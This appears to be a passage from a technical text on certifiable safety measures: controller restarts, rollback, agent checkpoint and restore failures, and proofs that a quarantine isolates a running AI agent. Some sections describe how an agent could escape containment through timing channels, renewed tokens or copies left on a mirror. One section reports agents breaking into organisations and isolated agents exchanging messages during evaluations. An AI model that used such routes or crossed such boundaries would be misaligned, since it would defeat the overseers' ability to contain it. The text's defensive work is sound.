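Restarting a machine's controller from a trusted image is also a rollback. It undoes whatever an intruder or a bug has done to the software, but the *plant*, the physical process under control, keeps running during the restart. *Guaranteed Physical Security with Restart-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) relies on most plants taking time to become dangerous. If the controller restarts often enough, it can't do damage between restarts, even when fully compromised.

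After each restart, the controller loads its software from read-only storage and keeps its outside connections closed. A backup controller runs the plant while the software calculates how long the main controller can safely run it. The software sets a separate hardware timer to that time, and only then starts the main controller and opens the connections. The timer accepts one setting per restart, so compromised software can't postpone the next restart.

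Let w be the time until the timer runs out and r the time a restart takes. The main controller may take over only if

1. every state the plant could reach within w + r seconds is safe, whatever commands it receives;
2. every state it could be in after w + r seconds belongs to the backup controller's recoverable set.

In the hot-water tank from the section on shields, the level has to stay between 1 and 99 litres, and can rise by at most 2 litres per second or fall by at most 1. If the tank holds L litres, the condition becomes

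w + r ≤ min((99 − L)/2, L − 1),

leaving aside the limit on how often the valve may move. With 50 litres in the tank and a restart time of 5 seconds, the main controller can have control for 19.5 seconds. With 90 litres, the level could reach 99 in 4.5 seconds, which is less than the restart takes. The backup controller therefore has to keep control until the level falls.

A restart doesn't remove the weakness that let the intruder in, so the intruder may return as soon as the connections open. The condition allows for this by assuming that the main controller is hostile every time. It is easier to meet in a warehouse, which may take many minutes to overheat, than in a drone, which falls 4.9 metres if its rotors stop for a one-second restart.

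The new software also has to read the plant's state from its sensors. If it assumed a default, it could fail as the landing-gear controller did.

### When security rules forbid the old version

Many devices won't install old software, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a version with a known weakness. Android's Verified Boot, for example, gives each system image a number called a rollback index. The device keeps a minimum index in protected storage and won't start an image with a lower one.

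Anti-rollback protection, which blocks software older than a set minimum version, can also block a rollback that an operator needs. Suppose version 5 of a robot's software brakes correctly but has a security hole, and version 6 closes the hole but sometimes brakes late. Leaving the minimum at 5 may let an attacker reinstall the version with the hole, but raising it to 6 prevents the operator from returning to the version that brakes correctly.

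One option is to delay raising the minimum allowed version. Android's guidance is to wait until the new version has started successfully. That is better than raising the minimum at once, but a successful start is hardly evidence that a robot brakes properly on a wet road.

Developers can also prepare the rollback as a new release that has version 5's braking code, the security fix and a number the device will accept. They have to do this before they raise the minimum the device accepts, because otherwise the robot has nothing to return to until the new release is ready. It also helps to give a new index only to releases that close a security hole, because operators can then move freely between releases that share an index.

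For a certificate, the minimum version m is part of the state. The invariant is that the device always holds at least one image that has a number of m or higher, has a proof of safe behaviour, and can read the data now on the device. The last condition is easy to forget. If version 6 has converted the robot's maps to a new format, version 5 may start normally and then have no map. Every update must preserve this invariant, just as every action must keep the toy robot within its braking distance. (Updates can also void the certificate itself, which a later section covers.)

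### What happens when agents resume

Few agent systems have a rollback to certify. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 covered retrieving stored information, 66 covered deleting it, and only 27 covered rolling anything back. That last count combines three abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an external effect. They note that the third is rarer still. They describe their collection as an overview of the field rather than a complete count.

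Systems that offer rollback differ in what they restore. Some save only the agent's conversation and progress, others the files in its working folder, and others a whole virtual machine. The preprint *Safe to Resume?* tested five such systems on 347 tasks each, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, the researchers restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example | Runs affected |
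|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. | The agent remembers that a file passed validation, but the file itself has reverted to an old template. | 1,166 (67%) |
| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments. | The agent remembers that the tests passed, but the code is from before the repair. | 489 (28%) |
| The outside world has changed. | A restored mailing list includes someone who has since left the company. | 198 (11%) |
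| The agent acts differently the second time. | A new random selection of tests misses a defect that the first one found. | 1,174 (68%) |
| The agent forgets an external effect. | It creates a second access key and loses track of the first. | 40 (2%) |

E2B, which saves a whole virtual machine including its memory, had no cases of the first two failures in 347 runs. It still had 55 cases of the third and 175 of the fourth, because a more complete snapshot doesn't restore anything outside the machine or remove the randomness of a language model.

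These percentages are probably a poor guide to how often a rollback causes actual harm. The researchers used a broad criterion, counting a difference as relevant if it could change the outcome of the task. The last failure, however, was rare mainly because few test tasks involved outside services, and an agent that handles payments all day would have far more opportunities for it.

The obvious remedy for the second failure is to restore everything together. The preprint *AgentRewind*, by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes a system that saves the agent's context and working folder at every decision and restores both to the same moment. It reuses logged results instead of repeating the calls that produced them. In tests on engineering tasks with two models, it completed more tasks than continuing or starting again did. Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests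 or other effects outside the folder.

A perfect restoration may also bring back the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs and estimates that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model made these judgements, with one reading per run. AgentRewind tries to avoid repeating the failure by giving the restored agent a summary of what went wrong, written by the agent whose judgement had just failed. Adding the summary makes the restored state different from the recorded one, so a proof about the recorded state doesn't automatically cover it.

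### Paying twice

In the preprint *ACRFence* (2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested for the fifth failure by running Claude Code with an open model, Qwen3-32B, on tasks with simulated outside services such as a bank. When they restored a checkpoint from before an irreversible action, the action took effect twice in all 10 runs, compared with none of the 10 runs without a restoration. The experiment is small, but restoring the checkpoint almost certainly caused the repeated actions.

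Banks guard against accidental repeat payments by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. This works when an ordinary program retries a payment, because it sends the same number again. But a restored language model writes the request afresh and may well generate a new number, so the bank treats it as a new payment.

A restored agent also reused a single-use approval in both of two attempts when the service checked only that the approval was genuine. The service refused every attempt when it kept its own list of used approvals. Zheng and colleagues also looked at 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensures an action takes effect exactly once.

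Saving a checkpoint before or after an action does not reliably solve this problem. *Safe to Resume?* reports a test on 96 workflows, each with a payment, a message or a change to some resource. The researchers interrupted each workflow between the action and the record of it. When the agent acted first and saved the record afterwards, 90 workflows failed, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved the record first, 93 failed, typically because it skipped an action that had never happened.

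In a better protocol, the software that runs the agent, rather than the language model, chooses a reference number and saves it with the intended request. It then sends the request and records the answer. If a crash leaves a request without a recorded answer, the software resends the request with the same number, and the bank either carries it out or returns the earlier result.

This works only if the list of requests is stored outside whatever the rollback restores, since the rollback would otherwise erase it. The bank also has to keep reference numbers for at least as long as anyone may restore an old snapshot. If it deletes them after a day, restoring last week's snapshot could still lead to a second payment.

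ACRFence is a proposal to log irreversible calls and have a second language model decide whether a new call repeats an old one. If it does, the agent receives the recorded answer. Otherwise, the agent needs explicit permission to take a new path. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the proposal. Because the second model could misjudge a call, as they acknowledge, it would be awkward to include in a trusted base.

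### An exact check

A second preprint with the same first author, *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026), replaces the language model's judgement with a proof. It covers four operations on a running agent. A *checkpoint* saves the agent's current state, a *fork* splits its work into branches, a *restore* returns to a checkpoint, and a *merge* combines branches. The paper's program decides whether a requested operation is safe.

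The main example is an agent that buys one laptop for a school. It reserves the budget, saves a checkpoint, and gets the school's approval for one purchase. It then forks to compare two suppliers, L and R. The rules permit one payment, which must come after the approval and before the shipment. If the agent pays R and later restores the checkpoint to look at L again, it could ask for a second approval or pay both suppliers.

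The checker can't rely on the agent's own account, because a restored agent doesn't remember what it has done. It uses a record that the agent can't change, which contains

1. the remaining workflow, and the results that the task still requires;
2. which calls refer to the same action;
3. what the system has already authorised, and how far each branch has got;
4. which set of rules applies to a call that is under way when the operation takes effect.

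The second item prevents double approval. The restored branch contains a new copy of the call that requests approval, but the record links both copies to the same purchase, so the system reuses the first approval. The two shipment calls are also the same action, since the school wants one laptop, but the payments to L and R are different actions. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact checker needs all four items. For each item, they give two situations that look the same without it but need opposite answers.

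To decide, the checker has to

1. list, for each result that is still possible, every order of calls that would complete it within the rules, given what the system has already authorised;
2. remove an order if following it could reach a point where some result is still possible according to the workflow but no listed order completes it from there;
3. repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

This resembles computing a shield's winning region. The orders that remain form the largest safe set, which becomes the agent's new rules.

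At the fork, the list has two orders, "pay L, ship" and "pay R, ship". At the start, each result has an order that completes it. After a payment to L, only L is still possible, and it can be completed. The checker doesn't need to remove anything, so it accepts the fork.

Suppose the rules had excluded supplier R. The list for R would then be empty, so one required result would have no way to finish, even at the start. Step 2 would also remove the order for L. The checker would reject the fork even though buying from L would be legal, because the request was to keep both suppliers open and the agent isn't allowed to drop one quietly. The school can sign away one supplier later, when the branches are merged and the other is selected.

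The same reasoning applies to a restore after the agent has paid R. Any order that includes a payment to L would add a second payment to the log, which the rules forbid. If the restored work must still be able to pay L, no safe order exists.

Sometimes one removal leads to another. In a second example, a software team needs a single workflow that keeps open two ways to release an update. The normal way is to get approval and then deploy, and the emergency way is to deploy and then file a report. The rules allow both orders, but not deploying first and getting approval afterwards. If the team deploys first, the workflow still treats the normal release as possible, but the rules leave no way to finish it, so the checker removes the emergency order. The emergency release then has no order left, so the checker removes the normal order too. No set of rules can keep both ways open, even though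 each is safe alone.

If the checker removes every entry from its list, it returns a proof that no safe version of the operation exists. The proof lists the removals in order and records which result got stuck, and at what point, for each one. A separate program can rebuild the original list and check every removal. With this proof, an operator in the middle of an incident can stop looking for a cleverer restore and turn to compensation instead.

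### What the proof covers, and for how long

Six modules in Lean, a proof assistant, verify the core of the method. They prove that the checker accepts exactly when a safe set of orders exists, that it handles all six forms of fork, restore and merge correctly, and that later calls preserve the guarantee. These proofs cover workflows in which each result has one fixed order of calls. Three other claims have only written proofs in the appendix: that the method extends to calls that can happen in any order, that all four items of the record are necessary, and that the running system behaves like an idealised one.

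The trusted base also includes the software that keeps the record and determines which calls count as the same action. If it treats two requests for the same purchase as different actions, the checker may approve both payments. Every tool call must also go through this software, and guaranteeing that is as hard here as it was for the monitors.

A verdict is valid only for the record that the checker examined. If the agent makes another call before the restore takes effect, even one that only reuses an old approval, the branch changes and the verdict may change too. The system therefore checks again immediately before the restore and then replaces all the rules in one step, so that a call under way at that moment falls entirely under either the old rules or the new ones.

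The checker might accept a restore before the payment to R but reject it a second later, so an operator who runs the check only during an incident may find that it is too late to roll back. To keep a rollback available, the system would have to run the check before every action and block any action that would leave no acceptable restore, much as a car's monitor does for braking.

The check is practical for small workflows. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, checking an accepted operation with up to 128 possible results took at most 53 milliseconds. The check slows down when calls can happen in any order, because the checker lists every order separately. Six such calls have 720 orders, which took about 50 milliseconds. Ten have 3,628,800, which at the same rate would take more than four minutes before each action. The designer of a larger workflow would therefore have to fix the order of most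 calls or divide the work into parts that don't affect one another.

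## Proving that a quarantine holds

A rollback can't erase what an agent has already done to the outside world, but a quarantine can prevent it from doing any more. The certificate for a quarantine is a set S of components, such as computers, storage areas and services. The checker also needs a list of permitted flows, each of which lets one component send data to another. It confirms that

1. the quarantined component is in S;
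2. no permitted flow leads from a component in S to one outside it;
3. S contains nothing that the quarantine should protect;
4. no component in S can change the list.

A set that meets the second condition is *closed*. As with an invariant set, whatever starts inside stays inside. The checker goes through the list only once, so even a million flows take little time to check.

### A host, a mirror and the internet

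Suppose an agent's host may connect to a package mirror, a server that keeps copies of software packages, and the mirror may connect to the internet to fetch new ones. The host has no direct internet connection, so an engineer might submit {host} as the certificate. The checker rejects it and reports the rule "host → mirror" as the reason. It also rejects {host, mirror} because of the rule "mirror → internet". The set {host, mirror, internet} is closed, but it contains everything the quarantine should protect.

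Staff can close {host, mirror} by deleting the rule that made the check fail, "mirror → internet", if they instead download the packages on another machine and carry them to the mirror on a disk. However, the disk must not carry anything back. Plugging it into an office computer to collect the next batch would create a new flow from the mirror to the office. Staff could avoid this by using write-once discs and destroying them after use.

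Data can flow in both directions over a connection, whichever side starts it. A download, for example, sends a request out before the package comes back.

A tool that only follows packets could miss the original problem, because no packet from the host reaches the internet. The mirror answers the host itself and opens separate connections. The closed-set check assumes that every component in S might pass on whatever it receives. The check can therefore be too strict, since the mirror's software may pass on nothing. But an engineer who wants to rely on that has to prove it, and the mirror's software then becomes part of the trusted base.

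### Checking real networks and policies

In a large cloud account, the list of flows follows from thousands of routes, firewall rules and access policies, and Amazon uses automated reasoning to work it out. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-Based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) describes Tiros, a tool that translates a network's configuration into logic and uses a solver to check whether any traffic could get from one place to another, without needing to send packets.

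*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) presents Zelkova, a related tool that does the same for access policies, which determine who may do what with a stored file or a service. Suppose a policy lets anyone read a file but refuses requests that come from outside the company without a ticket number. An outsider can still read the file by making up a ticket number. If an engineer asks whether the policy allows any request from outside, the solver finds this one. For a policy where it finds no such request, none exists, provided that the solver and the translation into logic are correct. *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (Rungta, 2022) takes its title from the scale at which Amazon was running these checks.

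Neither tool replaces the closed-set check. An engineer could use Tiros to find the flows between machines and Zelkova to find those that depend on credentials, but would still have to combine the results into one list. Otherwise the engineer might miss that an agent with no network route to a database can reach it through a service that accepts the agent's credentials.

### Imposing a quarantine on a running agent

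A closed set shows that a component is isolated now. An operator can impose a quarantine at any time only if, from every state the system may reach, the cut produces a closed set within the deadline k.

Credentials often determine the deadline. Suppose an agent gets an access token valid for 60 minutes just before it is quarantined. A service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time could keep accepting it for up to an hour. If the service also checks a list of revoked tokens and refreshes its copy every 5 minutes, the limit falls to 5 minutes after the token is added to the list.

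This bound holds if the service refuses all tokens while it can't fetch the list, but it goes back to 60 minutes if the service keeps using its old copy. The operator also has to prevent the agent from renewing its token, since there is no bound if the agent can keep renewing.

A quarantine is complete only when the last way out has closed. The delays in the table are for a hypothetical agent, except for Amazon's five-day limit on idle connections, which is real.

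| Way out | Delay without precautions | Delay with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| New connections | 10 seconds, until every firewall has the new rule | 10 seconds |
| Existing connections | Five days or more | 10 seconds, if the operator breaks them |
| Access tokens | 60 minutes | 5 minutes, with a revocation list |
| Requests waiting in a queue | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

With all the precautions, k is 15 minutes, and refreshing the revocation list more often wouldn't lower it. To lower k, the operator would have to find a way to empty the queue. Even in the 5 minutes for tokens, an agent that sends ten requests per second can send 3,000.

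The boundary must also account for what the agent did before the cut. If the agent could write to the mirror last week, the mirror may now hold a copy of the agent, or a token that the copy could use. S therefore has to contain every component that the agent could have affected, directly or through others, since it was last known to be harmless. No useful S exists for an agent with unrestricted internet access, so anyone who wants to be able to quarantine an agent later has to limit its reach from the start. A monitor between the agent and its tools can enforce this limit by refusing any action that would extend the agent's reach beyond what the operator can still cut off.

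### Isolation inside one computer

Within a single computer, the components are programs, and the kernel determines which of them can pass data to which. seL4 is a small kernel with machine-checked proofs that it does this correctly. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves upper bounds on what each program can write to and on how programs' permissions can change. The bound on permissions is the certificate's fourth condition, because a program that could extend its own permissions could create the missing flow.

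Two years later, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel also controls the flow of information. Their proof applies to the kernel's actual code, 8,830 lines of C. The proof uses a property called *noninterference*, which means that if two states look the same to an observer, they still look the same after any step. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates this with two machines, each with a public and a private register. The public values are equal and the private ones differ. If a program sets the public register to 1 only when the private register holds a particular value, the public registers no longer match, and an observer can infer something about the private ones.

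seL4's version of the property allows for indirect flows. A policy can let an agent send data to a filter, and let the filter send data to the network, without letting the agent use the network directly. The kernel guarantees that the agent can't go around the filter, but the filter itself needs a separate proof.

The theorem holds only if nobody reconfigures the communication channels between the separated parts of the system, according to slides by NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where the work took place. It therefore covers isolation that is in place from the start, rather than a cut that an operator imposes later. One could send all traffic through a small relay program that stops forwarding on command, but the relay would then need a proof too.

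The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must still be trusted, including about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware. The proofs also assume that no device misuses *direct memory access* (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. Hardware that restricts DMA exists, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration takes it into account. This is a problem for an agent that runs its language model on the same machine, because graphics cards normally use DMA. Either someone has to verify the card's driver, or the model has to run elsewhere.

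The problems so far have been in these assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the functional correctness proof was completed in 2009. In the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the code that starts the kernel. This is the project's own account, but it seems good evidence that the proofs work and that an auditor's time is best spent on what they don't cover.

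The available proofs also depend on the processor. The seL4 Foundation has announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, which Heiser (2026) had expected by the middle of the year. A proof for several processor cores running at once is still in progress, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

### A verified layer in Amazon's cloud

A cloud provider runs many customers' *virtual machines* on one computer, and software called a hypervisor keeps them apart. In December 2025 Amazon announced that it had split off the part of its hypervisor that enforces this separation, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and proved it correct. InfoQ (2026) reported on the engine's general release in June 2026. The engine comes with all servers that use Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

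The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines start and what resources they get, but it can no longer access a customer's memory directly. It must send requests to the isolation engine, which checks each one. The proof was about 260,000 lines long when Mulligan (2025) announced it to other researchers in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, and it has since grown to about 330,000.

The proofs for Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine don't yet cover the whole engine. In *Nitro Isolation Engine: Formally Verifying a Production Hypervisor*, Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) report that the verified parts include the core operations for managing virtual machines, and that the parts still to be verified include the management of attached devices. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the proofs assume a correct compiler and correct hardware. He calls the result the first formally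 verified cloud hypervisor. Columbia Engineering's *SeKVM* made a similar claim for an earlier academic system, so it is safer to call Amazon's the first in a major commercial cloud.

Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs. Until a customer, or someone the customer trusts, can run the checker on them, the customer has a credible statement from Amazon rather than a certificate. The engine also isn't a quarantine by itself, because an agent in a perfectly isolated virtual machine can still send email if the network rules permit it.

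### Timing and shared hardware

Programs that can't exchange data directly can still communicate through timing. Suppose two virtual machines share a cache, a small fast memory close to the processor. Heavy use of the cache by one machine slows the other's reads, so the first can send a 1 by using the cache heavily and a 0 by leaving it idle. At one bit per second, sending a 256-bit key takes a little over four minutes.

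seL4's proof of confidentiality doesn't cover such *timing channels*. Trustworthy Systems describes work on proving that the kernel can close them, but that work isn't finished. Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024), in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, argue that the isolation available on ordinary hardware is too weak to protect secrets from malicious code on the same machine. Their remedy needs support from the processor itself.

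How much hardware customers share depends on the type of server. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, each virtual machine has its own processor cores, except on the cheaper "burstable" types, but some virtual machines share the largest cache.

A timing channel is useful to a quarantined agent only if something outside the quarantine can receive the signal. The channel can't delete a file or make a payment by itself, but the agent could use it to leak a password to someone who can. For a single suspect agent, the simplest precaution is probably a physical machine that it shares with no other workloads, so that the certificate doesn't need a theorem about caches.

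### When the list of flows is wrong

All these proofs fail if the real system permits a flow that isn't on the list. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another security evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

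In each case, the developers relied on a boundary that didn't exist in the real environment. A checker given a list based on the developers' beliefs might well have accepted a certificate for that boundary.

Generating the list of flows from the running configuration instead of a design document helps catch mistaken rules, because they appear in the list and make the check fail. This doesn't find flows that aren't in any configuration file, such as those created by a bug in a shared service. Operators can look for these by placing a test program inside the boundary and having it try to contact a server outside. A successful connection shows that the certificate is wrong, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the quarantine holds, just as one successful braking test is weak evidence that a robot will stop reliably. However, the test is easy to repeat after every change.

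### Networks that have to stay connected

Many networks can't be divided into closed sets, because a web server is of little use if it can't reach its database. A weaker claim may still hold: a defender who reacts to an intruder can always keep the damage within limits. In the preprint *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) certify this for a small model network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server.

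The intruder starts on the gateway, and the two sides take turns. The intruder can spread along a link or try to knock out a host it controls, but it gets only two knockout attempts. The defender can inspect, isolate, reconnect or repair one host per turn. The database and the backup must never both be compromised or destroyed. At least three hosts must also stay in operation, so the defender can't isolate them all.

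The certificate is the winning region of this game, the set of states from which the defender can always prevent a violation. The model has 150,000 states, of which 100,000 already break the requirement. The winning region contains 23,730 of the other states, including the starting state, so a successful defence exists. From the remaining 26,270, the intruder can force a violation within four moves. If the starting state had been among these, the result would have proved that no defence works, which testing against simulated intruders cannot do.

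Hsain and Almuhammadi also certified four variants of the network, including one with no limit on destruction. They then trained two learning programs to play against each other inside the winning region. In the original network, 53.9% of the hosts were clean on average. Removing a forgotten link from the gateway to the workstation raised the average to 80.7%, while adding many more links lowered it to 22.7%. Yet the winning regions of these two variants differ by only 548 states. A network with a valid certificate can therefore still have most of its hosts infected or out of service most of the time.

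Two of the model's assumptions make the defender's task easier than it would be in practice. First, isolating a host takes effect in a single move, whereas a real isolation that takes five minutes would give the intruder time for many more moves. Second, both players see the complete state. Although the model distinguishes detected from undetected compromises, the defender's strategy can depend on both, and a real defender wouldn't know which hosts with undetected compromises to isolate. A certificate for a defender with partial information would be harder to obtain but more convincing.

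The number of states is another obstacle, because each additional host multiplies it by five. A similar model with ten hosts has about 469 million states, and one with twenty has about 4.6 × 10¹⁵.

### Fences for drones

A drone's boundary is a *geofence*, usually a polygon on a map, and the monitor has to decide whether the drone is inside it. NASA's PolyCARP library provides algorithms for this check, with proofs in the theorem prover PVS, but the proofs assume exact arithmetic. Moscato, Titolo and colleagues showed in *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm* (2019) that rounding can produce a wrong answer even for a point far from the edges. Their version of the algorithm returns a warning whenever rounding might have changed the result, and a monitor can treat the warning as "outside".

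A monitor that enforces a drone's geofence needs a margin, because it must act before the drone crosses the boundary. NASA's Safeguard, which Dill, Young and Hayhurst presented in 2016, is a separate device that enforces the geofence independently of the drone's autopilot. It first warns the autopilot and, if the warning doesn't work, ends the flight.

If the device ends the flight by cutting the motors, the drone keeps moving forward as it falls. From a height of 100 m, the fall takes about 4.5 seconds without air resistance, and a drone flying at 15 m/s travels 68 m in that time. With a delay of half a second before the motors stop, the device has to act at least 75 m from the fence. A drone that sets off across a field 150 m wide at that speed and height would therefore get about halfway. At a height of 30 m, the margin is only about 45 m. (Air resistance shortens the path in still air,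 but it also prolongs the fall, which gives the wind more time to carry the drone.)

If the autopilot also needs half a second to react, the drone covers another 7.5 m, so the warning must come earlier, at about 83 m from the fence. Braking at 5 m/s² is then enough to avoid a shutdown. Each second of braking reduces the distance the drone would travel forward in a fall, including the delay, by about 25 m, while bringing the drone at most 15 m closer to the fence.

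A drone that falls inside its geofence is still quarantined, but it hasn't stopped safely. The geofence protects people outside it, so the operator has to make sure that nobody is under the drone.

The margin also has to cover position error, so if the receiver may be wrong by 5 m, the margin must be 5 m wider. No fixed margin is enough if somebody forges the GPS signal and the drone calculates a false position. Safeguard's design therefore allows for other position sources where GPS alone isn't reliable enough.

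## Testing the certificate against an adversary who controls inputs

If somebody forges the GPS signal, a drone can leave its geofence even if the proof is correct. The proof is about the drone's true position, but the monitor has only a measured one. If that measurement is wrong by 100 m, the monitor applies the correct rule to the wrong position. All the earlier certificates have the same gap. For example, the condition d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 protects the toy robot only if the monitor's value of d is the real number of free squares.

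### Errors with a rate and errors without one

If two sensors each miss an obstacle in one check out of 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss it in about one check in a million. An engineer can decide whether that rate is acceptable. But the rate no longer applies if an attacker controls both sensors, because the attacker can make them miss the obstacle every time, or only when a crash is certain to follow.

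Suppose a car has three sensors that each measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and an attacker controls at most one. If the sensors read 40 m, 40 m and 10 m, the distance is 40 m, because at least one of the two matching readings comes from an uncompromised sensor. If the sensors also have small random errors, the median reading is still close to the true distance, because it always lies within the range of the two uncompromised readings, whatever the third sensor reads.

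With only two sensors, which read 40 m and 10 m, there are two possibilities. Either the obstacle is at 40 m and the second sensor is corrupted, or it is at 10 m and the first one is. The monitor receives the same readings in both cases, so it has to make the same decision. The car needs 26.25 m to stop. If the monitor lets it drive on, it may crash, and if the monitor stops it, the stop may be needless. A faster computer or a better detection program wouldn't help, because the readings contain nothing that separates the two cases. (Earlier readings help only against a clumsy attacker. A sudden jump from 40 m to 10 m would look suspicious, but the attacker can lower the reading gradually.)

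An attacker who controls two of three sensors can make the two false readings agree and outvote the correct one. In general, a system needs at least 2q + 1 sensors of this kind to withstand q corrupted ones.

### Removing any 2q channels

A set of sensors makes a system *observable* if their readings over some period determine the system's state. Two position readings taken a second apart give a robot's average speed over that second, but speed readings alone can't determine where it started, however many there are.

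Research on *secure state estimation* provides the general result. A system's state can be recovered despite q corrupted channels only if it can still be determined after removing any 2q channels. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) shows that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a class of nonlinear systems, as was already known for linear ones.

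The factor of two has the same cause as in the example with two sensors. Suppose two states differ only in their outputs on 2q channels. If the system is in the first state, the attacker can make q of those channels match the second. The other q still match the first, and either group could be the corrupted one. The same rule applies to error-correcting codes, and *On Redundant Observability* (2018) proves the equivalence for linear systems.

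For example, a robot with two position sensors and ten speed sensors can't withstand one corrupted channel, because removing both position sensors leaves its position unknown, however many speed sensors it has. A third position sensor would solve the problem.

For a linear model, this condition can have its own certificate. For each set of 2q channels, the certificate contains a matrix that recovers the state from the remaining channels, and the checker confirms each matrix by multiplication. With eight channels and q = 1, the certificate contains 28 matrices. Evidence that the condition fails is shorter, because it needs only one change of state that shows up on at most 2q channels.

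According to *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019), attacks on actuators, such as motors or valves, add to the requirement, and each corrupted actuator also counts twice. For more general nonlinear systems, *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) gives a sufficient condition, but its method runs many estimators in parallel.

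*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025), a preprint, presents methods that can recover the state with half or more of the sensors corrupted, but only under extra conditions. This is consistent with the 2q rule, which covers the worst attack. If three of five sensors gave three different false distances and the other two agreed, anyone would guess which two to believe, but a certificate can't assume that an attacker would let the false readings differ.

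### An attack budget for the monitor

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies the 2q rule to a monitor that switches to a backup controller. It is a single-author preprint and relies for some points on a companion manuscript still in preparation.

The system is a mobile network in which a learned program shifts load between neighbouring cells, the areas that base stations serve. A verified controller takes over if a cell gets too close to overload. The main example has six cells in a ring and eight measurement channels. Six of the channels carry load figures derived from phone reports, which an attacker with enough phones can influence. The other two are counters inside the base stations, which a phone can't forge.

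The theorem is about a monitor that leaves the learned program in charge until the load has actually left a permitted region. Such a monitor can guarantee safety against q corrupted channels if and only if the system meets the 2q condition. The proof assumes that

1. the measurements contain no noise;
2. the attacker controls the same channels throughout;
3. the switch happens without delay;
4. the learned program can push the system into the state that the attacker wants to hide.

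If the first assumption, the 2q condition, fails, no monitor of this kind can guarantee safety at any noise level, but even if it holds, the guarantee is absolute only without noise. The second assumption is more worrying, because the companion manuscript reportedly describes systems that withstand a fixed attack but fail when the attacker changes channels. If the fourth assumption fails, that can help the defender. In a version where the program could directly adjust only one or two of the six cells, it couldn't reach the hidden state.

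The *attack budget* is the largest number of corrupted channels for which the guarantee holds, which is 1 in the main example. Al-Eryani simulated an attack on two channels against a monitor that accepted whichever of the possible states the attacker preferred. The monitor never triggered. The load left the safe region at step 16 and reached 53 times the limit, because the model is linear and nothing in it stops the load from growing. A monitor using a plain least-squares estimate, which Al-Eryani calls current practice, did trigger in time. Exceeding the budget removes the guarantee, but a particular monitor may still work.

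This attack also requires a precise model of the network. When Al-Eryani gave the attacker a model that was wrong by 1%, the attack became detectable in 92% of 400 random trials. With an error of 0.5%, it became detectable in 76%.

### Raising the budget

A monitor only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on, not the whole state. For example, if the safety rule limits only the total load, it doesn't matter if an attacker can hide a shift of load from one cell to another.

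In the six-cell example, a rule about one particular cell, or about two cells on opposite sides of the ring, raised the budget from 1 to 2. A rule about the total raised it to 3, while rules about three cells left it at 1. Al-Eryani also tried 32 networks of three types. A rule about the total raised the budget in 78% of them, but never in those where the cells formed a one-way chain. Engineers can't choose a rule merely because it is easy to defend, however. If one overloaded cell can cut off emergency calls, a limit on the total load isn't an adequate safety requirement.

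More counters help too, especially if the attacker can reach only the phones' channels.

| Trusted counters | Budget if any channel may be corrupted | Budget if only the phones' channels may be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

The jump from 1 to 6 happens because three counters determine the state on their own. The monitor can then ignore the phones, so all six of their channels can be false without affecting it. But the counters are now part of the trusted base, and none of these results apply if an attacker gets into the base station.

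The budget also depends on where the counters are placed. On this ring, two counters in adjacent cells gave a budget of 2, while two as far apart as possible gave 1. Al-Eryani warns that another layout could reverse this, so engineers have to calculate the best positions for each network. Testing every set of channels soon becomes impossible as networks grow, but a method based on the model's eigenvectors took about three minutes to find that a 500-cell network had a budget of 125 channels.

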